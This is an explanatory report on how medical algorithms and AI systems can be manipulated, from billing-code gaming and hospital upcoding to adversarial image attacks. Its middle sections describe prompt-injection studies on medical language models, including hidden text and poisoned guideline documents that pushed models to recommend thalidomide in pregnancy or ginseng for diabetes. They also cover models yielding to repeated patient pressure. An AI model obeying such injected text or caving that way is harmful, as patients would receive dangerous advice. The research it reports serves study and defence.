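# When and how to intervene against the manipulation of medical AI, and who should decide

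## The question and the systems it concerns

Medical algorithms take data about a patient and return a diagnosis, a risk score, a payment decision or a place in a queue. Some follow fixed rules written by a committee, while others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past cases. Both depend on data whose supplier often has a stake in the result. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), a group of physicians, computer scientists and lawyers mostly at Harvard, described in *Science* how people might shape such data to get the result they want. Their paper, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, left open "when and how to intervene".

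One of the paper's examples concerns opioids. American insurers had responded to rampant overprescription by using predictive models to score patients or prescribers for risk, and had begun to refuse prescriptions based on the scores. A physician might be certain that her patient desperately needs OxyContin but know that the score will be too high. If software could find a pattern of billing codes, or a few phrases, that guarantee approval, she could get the prescription approved by typing them into the record. The change could be very small. In the paper's figure of such an attack, "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse" becomes "lumbago and chronic alcohol dependence", and the patient's opioid risk drops from high to low. The risk model in the figure is hypothetical, but researchers had already fooled real text classifiers by swapping synonyms.

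When a physician words her input to change a model's score that she believes is wrong, the insurer sees manipulation, because she has shaped the input to get a chosen output and a doctor who sells prescriptions could type the same phrases. To the physician, who examined the patient, overriding the score looks like ordinary clinical judgment. An insurer that hardens its model against odd phrasing therefore also blocks physicians who are right, and a regulator that orders insurers to defer to physicians' wording also helps fraudsters. Any rule about manipulation is also a rule about override, whether or not its writers intend that.

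### What the 2019 paper claimed

The opioid scenario was hypothetical. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found cutting-edge attacks in health care, but they argued that the motives already existed. Providers (clinicians and hospitals) had long shaped their records to influence payers (insurers and public programmes), and payers were using machine learning for more of the checking. Researchers had also found ways to fool essentially every type of model they had studied, and the defences they knew of reduced accuracy.

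The paper did not call for holding back vulnerable algorithms until they were resilient, which its authors thought might do more harm than good. They weighed the internet pioneers' "procrastination principle" of leaving some problems until later, and suggested modest steps such as fingerprinting data when it is captured. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of the authors worked, summarized the argument as one about interests and process controls, which purely technical fixes would not settle.

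Samuel Finlayson, the first author, was worried enough about misreadings to publish his own *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). In it he wrote that adversarial attacks were "Nowhere close!" to being the biggest concern in medical machine learning. He was more concerned about dataset shift (when a model is used on patients unlike those it was trained on), models that pick up confounders instead of disease, discriminatory bias, overdiagnosis and job displacement. He also thought it unlikely that people would use such attacks to hurt patients, because pacemaker hacks had existed for more than a decade and hardly anyone seemed motivated to carry them out. He wrote the paper anyway because senior people at hospitals and insurers were spending heavily on machine learning and generally had not heard of the problem.

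Finlayson was more worried about insurance claims, where he knew of providers already investing in software to optimise their coding. The premise of the opioid scenario has also become more common since then. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization, the approval a payer must give before it covers a treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) gives a higher figure, 68%, for companies that sell individual major medical policies, but this includes companies that were only exploring its use. Only 12% reported using or exploring AI to deny prior authorizations, which is what the model in the scenario does.

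### Manipulation, gaming and override

*Adversarial manipulation* means shaping the data given to an algorithm to obtain a chosen output, whether or not any single item is false. It includes *adversarial examples*, which are inputs deliberately crafted to make a machine-learning model err. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained and then attacked models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. Their method calculates which direction of change in each pixel would increase the model's error, moves each pixel a tiny step in that direction, trims the total change to keep it under a fixed limit, and repeats. Each round replaces the image x with Π(x + ε·sgn(∇L)), where L measures the model's error, ∇L is the slope of that error with respect to each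 pixel, sgn keeps only the direction, ε is the step size and Π does the trimming. The attacks worked with and without access to the model's internals. In one case, a model rated a harmless mole benign with more than 99% confidence, then rated it malignant with 100% confidence after changes that no human eye could detect.

The opioid scenario fits this narrower definition badly. If the physician is right about her patient, the model was wrong before she typed anything, and although her phrases manipulate it, they push it towards the correct answer.

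*Gaming* is manipulation by people who use a system in the ordinary way, for instance by choosing codes or treatments for their effect on a score. *Evaluation of Payer Policies to Reduce Low-Value Medical Device–Based Procedure Use* notes that after initiatives to reduce inappropriate procedures for opening coronary arteries, physicians began to code more patients as having unstable angina, a diagnosis that helps to justify the procedure. Some of those patients surely had unstable angina, and the rise in the count does not show which ones. In a related case, the Endocrine Society advised leaving a true code for metabolic syndrome off certain claims, a practice that adds nothing false to the claim.

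*Upcoding* means billing for a costlier service or a sicker patient than the facts support. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a literature review, describes a patient who came in for a tetanus booster. The bill was for an office visit about a medical problem and listed back pain, which the patient denied having. The record contained no history or examination.

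An *override* is an open, recorded decision by an authorised person to depart from an algorithm's output, as when a pharmacist confirms an unusual dose with the prescriber and enters a code that releases payment. A *covert workaround* achieves the same effect by altering the inputs without disclosing the change. In the interview study *Motives and modifying factors for giving or rejecting psychiatric diagnoses*, a physician describes a patient who had anxiety attacks before an exam. The attacks did not yet amount to an anxiety disorder, but the physician recorded one to prescribe a drug, and called it a "functional diagnosis". This case involved no machine learning, and such workarounds are much older than machine-learning models. In a survey of American physicians, Wynia and colleagues' *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (2000), as summarised in Relias Media's *Study: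 MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment*, 28% reported exaggerating a patient's condition to help avoid an early discharge, 24% changing a diagnosis code and 10% recording signs or symptoms that the patient did not have. These figures are self-reported, so the true shares may well be higher.

### Diagnostic models, payment models and allocation rules

The form manipulation takes depends on who supplies the data, who owns the algorithm and who profits from a given output. The table has two rows for payment models because insurers are potential manipulators in one and potential targets in the other.

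| System | Who supplies the data | Who owns the algorithm | Who gains from which output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic models | The clinician or hospital that takes the image or test | Usually a device maker or the hospital | A provider gains from a finding that justifies a paid procedure, a payer from one that does not |
| Prior authorization and claims review | Physicians and billing staff | The insurer or its contractor | Providers, and often patients, gain from approval; the insurer saves by refusing |
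| Risk adjustment | The insurer, drawing on providers' records | The public programme that pays the insurer | The insurer gains from more diagnoses and more severe ones |
| Transplant allocation | The transplant hospital | A national body | The candidate and the hospital gain from a higher rank; the candidates they overtake lose |

In the mole example, a diagnostic model estimates the probability of melanoma from a dermatologist's photograph. As long as the result only advises the dermatologist, she has no reason to fool the model. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if the model rates it malignant. A fraudster could submit pictures of other people's melanomas, but the insurer could respond by checking identity, since skin images are often about as distinctive as fingerprints. The fraudster could still alter the right patient's picture imperceptibly,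 or just rotate it. Rotation is hard to write a rule against because a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. In 2019 Finlayson could find no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. He guessed that many physicians who would never submit a fake image would be comfortable picking the most favourable of several real ones.

The opioid patient's case illustrates payment models. Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans, uses a simpler version of the scenario's system, with fixed thresholds instead of machine learning. Its drug plans add up a patient's opioids in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a unit that converts each drug's dose into an equivalent dose of morphine. At 90 MME a day, the claim triggers an alert, and the pharmacist is expected to call the prescriber. In *Contract Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Part D Opioid Safety Edits*, a memorandum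 from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, Duran (2026) tells plans to give pharmacists either override codes they can use without contacting the plan or a help desk that can enter the override immediately. At 200 MME a day, a plan may block the claim. The patient then needs an exemption or a formal coverage decision. Under CMS's *A Prescriber’s Guide to Medicare Prescription Drug (Part D) Opioid Policies* (2025), the plan has 72 hours to make that decision, or 24 if waiting could seriously endanger the patient.

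So the physician in the scenario would have a legitimate way past the alerts. She would also be tempted to record cancer-related pain in a patient who does not have it, because patients with such pain are exempt. In January 2025 CMS widened the exemption to cancer survivors with chronic pain who have finished treatment, so a physician could then properly claim it for a patient for whom the same claim may have stretched the rule in 2024.

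The same patient encounters machine learning through NarxCare, a commercial score that more than 20 states have built into their prescription-monitoring databases. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that NarxCare's owner, Bamboo Health, computes the score by logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) from inputs such as dose, the number of prescribers and the number of pharmacies. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a woman with chronic pain who believes that her surgeries and many doctors counted against her. She may be right, but the story offers no evidence of this beyond her belief. Clinicians see the score and decide for themselves, so NarxCare differs from an insurer's denial model. Its published inputs are dispensing records, so a physician could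 not lower the score by rewording her notes and would have to change who prescribes or who dispenses.

The same visit also produces a claim, which the insurer reviews after the care. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points out that AI tools that draft the record of the visit can help providers assign billing codes with higher rates. If the patient belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, Medicare pays a private insurer to cover her. Under risk adjustment, it pays the insurer more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. This gives the insurer a reason to want more diagnosis codes recorded, even though it also has a reason to question a physician's codes when they raise its bills.

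One example of an allocation rule is the American transplant network's ranking of heart candidates, which depends partly on the treatment they are receiving. A hospital can therefore move a patient up the list by putting the patient on a temporary pump. Even if the hospital reports the treatment accurately, whether it has gamed the rule depends on why it chose the pump. A physician who thinks the rule understates her patient's danger can also apply openly for an exception, which is the override in this system. When a hospital obtains a heart by gaming the rule, another patient on the list goes without it, whereas the cost of an insurance claim that should have been refused is spread over everyone who funds the plan.

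### The two errors

A policy can fail by letting manipulation through, and it can fail by blocking a clinician who is right. Stricter rules reduce the first error and increase the second, unless they bring in new information that separates the two kinds of case. (Medicare's phone call to the prescriber is an attempt at that, if a weak one, since a dishonest prescriber will confirm the dose as readily as an honest one.)

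Among requests in which a clinician wants a result that the algorithm would refuse, let q be the share in which the clinician is right. Let B be the harm of blocking a request that is right and M the harm of letting through one that is wrong. Refusing every request causes an average harm of qB per request, and granting every request causes an average harm of (1 − q)M. Blanket refusal is therefore the better policy only if (1 − q)M is larger than qB.

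The value of q is hard to observe. Mello and colleagues cite a study in which Medicare Advantage plans reversed nearly 82% of the authorization denials that were appealed. That would suggest a high q if the appealed cases were typical, but patients and physicians appeal only a small fraction of denials and presumably choose the strong cases.

The quality of the algorithm helps somewhat, though indirectly, because a poor model leads to more refusals of people who should have been approved. When Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild NarxCare from its published description, the precision of their models (the share of flagged patients who really had the outcome) ranged from 0.01 to 0.32. In the best of these models, about two in three flags were false alarms. NarxCare's owner reports a precision of 0.75. The researchers' data and outcomes differed from the owner's, and they say they have not shown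 NarxCare's own scores to be wrong.

*External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* tested a second opioid score, built into the records software of the company Epic, on 704,764 primary care patients. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports that 2,362 patients had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and that the score had rated only 185 of them high-risk. The article also reports that the score was correct for 99.7% of the patients it rated low-risk, but so few patients had either outcome that a model rating everyone low-risk would have been correct about as often.

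B and M also fall on different people. If a plan wrongly blocks an opioid prescription, the patient suffers pain and perhaps sudden withdrawal, which Duran's memorandum warns is a significant risk. If the plan wrongly pays for one, the result may be an overdose, or the pills may reach someone else. The insurer sets the threshold but bears only part of either harm.

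## Finding out whether a system can be manipulated and whether it is

An insurer that wants to weigh these harms has to know how much manipulation there is, but most of the published evidence is about whether models can be fooled, which researchers test by trying to fool them in a laboratory. To find out whether physicians, hospitals or patients are fooling a system in practice, someone has to look at real claims and charts and decide which entries are wrong. A model that fails every laboratory test may never be attacked, because nobody gains from fooling it. Providers, on the other hand, were upcoding against simple payment formulas long before anybody thought of testing such a formula for robustness.

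### Tests on medical models

When Finlayson and colleagues attacked three medical image classifiers in 2018, they knew of no earlier work that discussed such attacks on medical systems in any depth. They had built the classifiers themselves by retraining a standard image-recognition network on public collections of medical pictures. Most successful medical image models started from one of a few such networks, so an attack developed against one might well work against another. Specialists also often disagree about borderline images, so a human reviewer might not notice tampering. Hospitals replace software slowly (in 2013 most of them still coded diagnoses with a system published in 1978), so a known weakness could stay open for years. No hospital was running the three models, so the experiment showed only that an attacker could fool models of that design. The case that anyone would attack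 a system in use rested on an argument about motive.

The recent tests concern language models, which are open to *prompt injection*. In this attack, someone places text in the model's input and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tried this on three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks for advice and the injected text pushes the model towards a bad recommendation. The recommendations ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Each conversation had six turns, and the researchers' software added the hidden text to the patient's message at the third. The text used the patient's circumstances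 to make the milder recommendations sound reasonable, and included invented research or guidelines to support the most dangerous ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn.

Three runs of each scenario on each model gave 108 attacked conversations, and the researchers ran another 108 without an attack for comparison. The attack succeeded in 102 of its 108 conversations (94.4%), whereas the models made the unsafe recommendation in only 4 of the others (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave in every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave in 30 times out of 36, and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Two turns later the bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations. (The paper also gives a success rate of 33 in 36 for its "extremely high-harm" scenarios. Its own list has five of these, which would make 45 conversations,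 so the authors may have swapped two labels. The rate is above 90% either way.)

In October 2025 the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four of five. With so few runs, a model that failed every time could still have a true failure rate of about one half. But the results make it unlikely that only the cheap models had the problem.

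All of these rates apply only once the attacker has got text into the conversation. In the flagship test, the attacker was assumed to have malicious code in the patient's browser, which changed her message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could presumably also rewrite the answer on her screen, without having to fool the model. So 94.4% is the chance that an attack succeeds after a break-in, and a hospital cannot use it to estimate how often anyone will try. That depends partly on motive. It is hard to see who would gain by getting thalidomide to a pregnant stranger, but a seller of ginseng has an obvious reason to tamper with medical advice, and the ginseng attacks succeeded in all 45 conversations.

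By the sixth turn, the models were repeating mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of the 36 opioid conversations that nobody had tampered with. Someone who found such advice in a real log and blamed an attacker could therefore easily be wrong.

A plain success rate also treats all bad answers alike. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026; a different Lee) is a benchmark that grades the harm. Its 9,697 items are mostly harmless or borderline medical questions, but they include 1,226 attacks. In a direct attack, the malicious text is in the user's question. In an indirect attack, it is in a document that the system looks up before answering, such as a false update to a guideline. Another language model graded the potential harm of each answer from 0 to 4. The table shows how often attacks led to at least moderate harm (a grade of 2 or more) and to severe harm (3 or more) for five of the 13 models,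 without any added defence.

| Model | Direct attack: moderate or worse | Direct attack: severe | Indirect attack: moderate or worse | Indirect attack: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 70B (medical) | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

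Most of the harmful answers were severely harmful when the attack came through the user's question, but when it came through a document, many were only moderately harmful and the models differed a great deal. Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B tied at 59.4% for moderate or worse harm, but severe harm was more than twenty times as common in Llama's answers. A hospital comparing them by the usual success rate would see no difference. Medical training did not protect Meditron, which did worse than the general-purpose models in every column.

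Lee, Jang and Choi say the gap arises because a poisoned document tends to change an answer's framing or cited sources more often than the treatment it recommends. A model can obey an injected instruction to cite a bogus guideline and still recommend a safe dose. But the benchmark does not record obedience separately. Both of its measures come from the same harm scale, so it shows a gap between moderate and severe harm. The gap between obeying an instruction and causing harm is an inference from that result.

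A falling success rate can therefore mislead someone choosing a defence. The researchers tried four light defences, such as having a small model clean the user's question or the retrieved documents. Cleaning the documents raised the rate of moderate or worse harm for MedGemma 4B from 64.1% to 65.6%, but lowered severe harm from 21.9% to 18.8%. Under direct attack, an instruction to put the system's own rules first raised severe harm for Llama 3.1 8B from 76.1% to 86.6%. Defences can also block honest users. With the combined defence, Meditron 70B wrongly refused 33.6% of harmless questions, up from 16.0%. Under direct attack, no combination of model and defence brought severe harm below 50.7%.

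These percentages need careful interpretation. The 8,515 graded answers come to 131 attacks for each model and setting, so the 1.6% in the table is a single answer. The grading model returned a readable verdict only 72.8% of the time, and the researchers counted every unreadable verdict as harm. This is cautious for a safety test, but it inflates the rates, probably more for direct attacks, since some of the indirect rates are too low to contain many unreadable verdicts. Qwen 2.5 72B wrote attacks and graded answers, and was also one of the models tested. Every indirect attack starts with the poisoned document already in the model's input, so the benchmark doesn't measure how hard it is to get the document there.

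A model can also give in to pressure without any hidden text. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in the role of an emergency physician, with the relevant guideline in their instructions. Another model played a patient who wanted something the guideline advised against: a CT scan for a migraine-type headache, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. The patient repeated the request over ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as describing her fear or citing a study she had read. Each model went through every combination of request and tactic five times, which made 75 encounters per model and 1,425 in total.

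The share of encounters in which the model agreed to the request ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. The rate varied little among the five tactics, from 35.1% to 39.3%, but more among the requests, from 27.2% for opioids to 37.9% for antibiotics and 44.0% for scans. GPT-5's average of 17.3% came entirely from the headache cases, where it ordered the scan 52% of the time; it never prescribed the opioids or the antibiotics. Newer models were not consistently more resistant, and GPT-5 mini gave in five times as often as the older GPT-4.1 nano. Three language models judged the outcomes by majority vote, and two physicians who checked 95 of the conversations agreed almost perfectly with their verdicts on whether the model had given in.

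Peng and colleagues describe this as legitimate patient pressure rather than exploitation. The distinction matters for counting manipulation, because a frightened patient who asks ten times for a scan is not shaping data to deceive anyone, while one who invents a previous doctor who "always" ordered it perhaps is. A simulation cannot show how many real patients do that. The guideline also made every request wrong by design, so q was zero, and a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly, even if it would also refuse care a patient badly needed. The experiment did not put human physicians under the same pressure, so it is unclear whether 27.2% for opioids is worse than what happens in emergency departments now.

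A false statement in a record can have the same effect whether someone planted it or wrote it by mistake. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) reports that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai put more than a million prompts to nine language models and found that the models can repeat false medical claims when these appear in realistic hospital notes. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes what seems to be the same study and gives a rate of 32% for the original prompts. In one example, a discharge note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models failed to flag the advice as unsafe. A hospital doesn't need to know who wrote such a note to protect patients from the error, but it does need to know this to find out whether it has an adversary.

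### Attacks on systems in use

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that went wrong, includes Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), an article about the thalidomide and ginseng simulation. No patient took part in that study, so counting database entries as attacks would include laboratory work. A security researcher talking a live medical chatbot into giving bad advice is a different kind of event, because the product is real but the researcher wants to expose the weakness rather than profit from it. Evidence of manipulation in practice would be a case in which somebody shaped the input to a working system for their own gain.

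As of 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no cutting-edge attack of this kind, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that none had happened. Experts disagree about borderline images anyway, so their disagreement over one wouldn't reveal a successful attack. American hospitals also keep their records in hundreds of systems with no shared way to verify that a message is intact, so an outside auditor might have little to check a message against. An insurer that discovered an attack would also have reasons to keep quiet, since publicity might teach others how to do it.

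The search for manipulation is more promising in billing. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2018 that upcoding is arguably already an adversarial attack on a reimbursement algorithm, because it often involves finding subtle combinations of codes that raise the payment. They added that each code could be truthful. The algorithm may be only a published table of prices, but it is in use, people profit from its output, and the claims are recorded and can be counted.

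### Hospital billing

American insurers often pay a hospital a fixed sum for an admission, set by the admission's payment group. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that secondary diagnoses (conditions other than the main reason for the stay) can move an admission into a group for more severe cases. Insurers pay more for such a group because its patients are expected to need more care. Coders used to search the charts for these diagnoses by hand, but software can now scan the notes and laboratory results and propose them.

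Wennberg and colleagues wrote their report for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American insurers, which published it in March 2026. It concerns women giving birth, particularly those diagnosed with acute anaemia from blood loss. Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study* reports that in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from about 4% to over 12% in the three years to March 2025. According to the association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, the condition typically requires treatment such as a blood transfusion, but many of the women coded as having it never had a transfusion. The extra anaemia diagnoses added $22 million to the cost of maternity admissions in one year. The association also published much larger estimates for hospital care in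 general, which HFMA (2026), the hospital finance managers' association, gives as $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients.

In September 2026 the association published a second analysis, covering 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes it at length. The association used de-identified claims from its member companies to examine the increase in patients whom hospitals documented as having complex conditions. It estimated that this increase had added $942 million to the companies' spending. The two analyses cover overlapping periods, so adding their totals would count some of the money twice.

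The estimate measures growth since 2023, but nobody has shown that hospitals coded correctly that year. If they were already upcoding, the estimate excludes that earlier upcoding. Hospitals may also have been missing real diagnoses, in which case some of the $942 million is money that insurers would already have been paying if the coding had been complete.

The association then traced about 70% of the extra money to secondary diagnoses that had moved claims into higher-paying groups. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* reports more than 55,000 additional complex cases and $653 million in additional payments, or about $11,800 per case. The association wrote that many of these diagnoses may rest on a single laboratory value, which software can find easily. After major surgery, for example, a low blood count is enough to suggest anaemia, and a program can look for low blood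 counts in every chart in the hospital.

The last step was to compare the diagnoses with the treatment. Among the hospitals whose coding had grown fastest, a rising share of bowel operations was coded as complex. If the patients had become sicker, more of them should have needed intensive care, transfusions, second operations or longer stays. Digital Trends reports that all of these were similar or lower. The association called this "a clear disconnect between coding and treatment".

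The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked the context needed to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month earlier, calls the claims about AI and coding "unsubstantiated" and points to an ageing population, hospitals' legal duty to code properly, and changes in the coding systems that lead hospitals to report more specific and more serious diagnoses. The companies that sell the software argue instead that the tools correct years of under-documentation, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. HFMA cites an expert on the hospitals' side who likewise attributes the rise to more accurate records.

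The treatment comparison makes it likely that the patients did not change, but it doesn't show whether the new codes are true. Older and sicker patients would have needed more care, so flat treatment is evidence against that explanation, at least for the bowel operations. Ageing is an even weaker explanation for the maternity figures, since the women giving birth in 2025 were not much older than those in 2022. But the association's finding that diagnoses rose while treatment stayed the same would also fit hospitals recording mild conditions they used to ignore, or upcoding.

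In a related objection from coding specialists, RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* argues that the March report misreads the rules for payment groups and secondary diagnoses. It points out that anaemia from blood loss is a common secondary diagnosis after a caesarean. Under American coding rules, a hospital may report a condition that it evaluated or monitored but never treated. It can therefore properly report anaemia for a woman whose blood count fell and whose doctors ordered repeat tests, even if she had no transfusion. Claims data would show that she had no transfusion but might not show the monitoring.

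Even if every code were true, the insurers might still be right that they are paying too much. The price of a payment group reflects what its patients cost on average. If software adds many milder cases to the group, the old price is too high for the new mix, and hospitals receive more than the care costs them. The remedy for that would be to recalculate the price, whereas false codes call for recovering the money and perhaps prosecuting. An analysis that cannot tell whether the extra payments come from false codes or a milder mix of patients does not strongly support either remedy.

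The evidence on how much of the growth is due to AI is thinner. Wennberg and colleagues note that oversight bodies and researchers repeatedly found rising coding intensity when people did the work by hand. Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) points out that the March analysis does not identify which AI tools the hospitals were using, if any. It shows only that coding rose while hospitals were buying such software. According to the September analysis, the new diagnoses are of a kind that software is good at finding. This fits the AI explanation, but a hospital could also have found them by hiring more coders and telling them to look at the blood tests.

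Public accounts dropped some of this caution. The association wrote that the increase in complex coding "appears to have added" the $942 million. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, a Reuters report (Niasse, 2026), attributed the added spending to the tools themselves. In March, Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) had said that hospitals were billing for more complex care than they provided, although Wennberg and colleagues expressly made no finding about clinical appropriateness or intent. AHIP, the insurers' lobby, then circulated the Axios sentence in *Analyses Find Hospitals Driving Up Health Costs With Opaque Billing Practices*.

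The association's members pay these bills and would benefit if regulators or employers saw the increase as abuse. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the analysis, but not to think the counts are wrong. The hospitals and the software companies have just as much at stake on the other side. The American Hospital Association accuses the insurers of upcoding too, in Medicare Advantage. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether a hospital's anaemia codes are accurate.

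A more convincing study would start from the dates on which hospitals switched the software on. If coding jumps at each hospital when its tool arrives, but not at the same time in hospitals that do not yet have one, the tool is a likely cause. Reviewers could then read a sample of charts from before and after, without knowing which were which, and judge whether each diagnosis was justified. The study could also examine diagnoses that do not affect payment. Software that only improves the record should find these about as readily as the ones that pay. If it finds mostly the ones that pay, somebody has probably tuned it for revenue. AI scribes, which draft the record of a visit, need the same comparison. After a clinic adopts one, codes could rise because physicians are billing for work they used to leave out, or only because the notes have become fuller.

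### From suspicious claims to a rate of manipulation

If an insurer skips such studies and instead trains a detector to pick out manipulated claims, even a small error rate on honest claims will produce many false alarms, because most claims are honest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an insurer receives 100,000 claims, that 2% of them are manipulated, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the manipulated claims) and a specificity of 95% (it passes 95% of the honest ones).

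| | Manipulated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 flagged claims, 1,800 (27%) are manipulated. The other 73% come from providers who did nothing wrong. In general, if p is the share of claims that are manipulated, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)). With the same detector and a manipulation rate of 10%, that share would be 67%. Raising the specificity to 99% while leaving the rate at 2% would give 65%. Improving the sensitivity helps much less. If a detector caught every manipulated claim but still flagged 5% of the honest ones, only 29% of its flags would be correct.

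If an insurer responds to a flag by asking for the chart, the 4,900 honest providers lose some time. If it refuses payment, it makes 4,900 errors of the second kind to prevent 1,800 of the first. Whether that is worth it depends on the harms B and M, but an insurer that knew only that its detector was "90% accurate" would probably not realise it faced this choice.

The same arithmetic makes it risky to estimate the amount of manipulation from the number of flags. The insurer in the example sees 6.7% of its claims flagged. If it knows the sensitivity s and the specificity c exactly, it can recover the true rate as (0.067 + c − 1) / (s + c − 1), which gives 2%. But if it believed the specificity was 94% when it is really 95%, it would estimate the rate at 0.8%, less than half the true rate. If it believed the specificity was 93.3%, it would conclude that there was no manipulation, because honest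 claims alone would account for every flag.

One way to look for upcoding is to compare diagnoses with treatment. This comparison flags patients who have an anaemia code but no transfusion, and nobody has published how often it flags codes that were entered honestly. That could happen often, because doctors frequently monitor anaemia without treating it. So even a large count of mismatched claims does not yet give a rate of upcoding.

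An insurer could estimate how often claims are manipulated by drawing claims at random, flagged or not, and having clinicians read the charts. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 1,000 claims should contain about 20 manipulated ones, and the insurer could place the rate between roughly 1.1% and 2.9%. The sample would also reveal manipulated claims that the detector missed, which a review of flagged claims cannot do. Most insurers would be reluctant to use clinicians' time this way, because about 980 of the 1,000 charts would show no manipulation.

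## Telling manipulation from honest advocacy and open override

Clinicians who read a random sample of charts to estimate the rate of manipulation need a rule for which charts to count. They would all count a chart with an invented symptom. They might disagree about a true diagnosis that a hospital recorded only because it pays, or about a code that a physician left out because it would trigger a refusal. Their decisions could change the estimate a great deal.

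Six questions come up in arguments about such charts. Is any statement false? Did someone withhold a relevant fact? Would the clinician have done the same without an algorithm? Do the people relying on the output know what she did? Who benefits? Could she have got the same result honestly? None of these questions is enough on its own, and their answers often support different conclusions about the same chart.

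### False statements and missing facts

Some statements are false whatever the motive behind them. In November 2025, Vohra Wound Physicians, which treats wounds in nursing homes, agreed to pay $45 million to settle a federal lawsuit. According to the Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*, the company had allegedly programmed its software to bill Medicare for surgical removal of tissue even when the physician had done only routine wound care, and to create false records to support those bills. No court ruled on the allegations. If they are true, the bills were false whether or not the scheme counts as manipulation.

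The test is harder to apply to an image with imperceptible noise. Finlayson and colleagues write that deliberately crafting such an image would be "overt fraud", but they include one in a figure whose caption describes attacks that need no "overtly fraudulent misrepresentation of the data". Both descriptions make some sense, because the altered photograph still shows the patient's own mole, and a dermatologist would describe it correctly, but the implied claim that this is the picture the camera took is false.

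The opioid phrase in the same figure replaces two terms. A physician can usually write "lumbago" honestly, because it is an old word for pain in the lower back. But "chronic alcohol dependence" is not a synonym for "chronic alcohol abuse". American psychiatry long treated them as separate diagnoses, with dependence generally the more serious, and billing codes still separate them. A physician who believes her patient has the milder condition but types "dependence" has recorded a wrong diagnosis. The hypothetical model absurdly lowers its estimate of the patient's risk in response, but the wrong diagnosis stays in the chart.

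The Endocrine Society's advice to leave out a true billing code involves no false statement. Finlayson and colleagues report that insurers were likely to refuse the code for metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes, for patients with obesity. The society's website therefore recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. In the paper's example, an insurer refuses a claim that lists metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity, but pays when high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high triglycerides (a blood fat) replace the syndrome. The paper calls this a "moral gray zone" because the advice arguably serves patients but can achieve the same result as upcoding.

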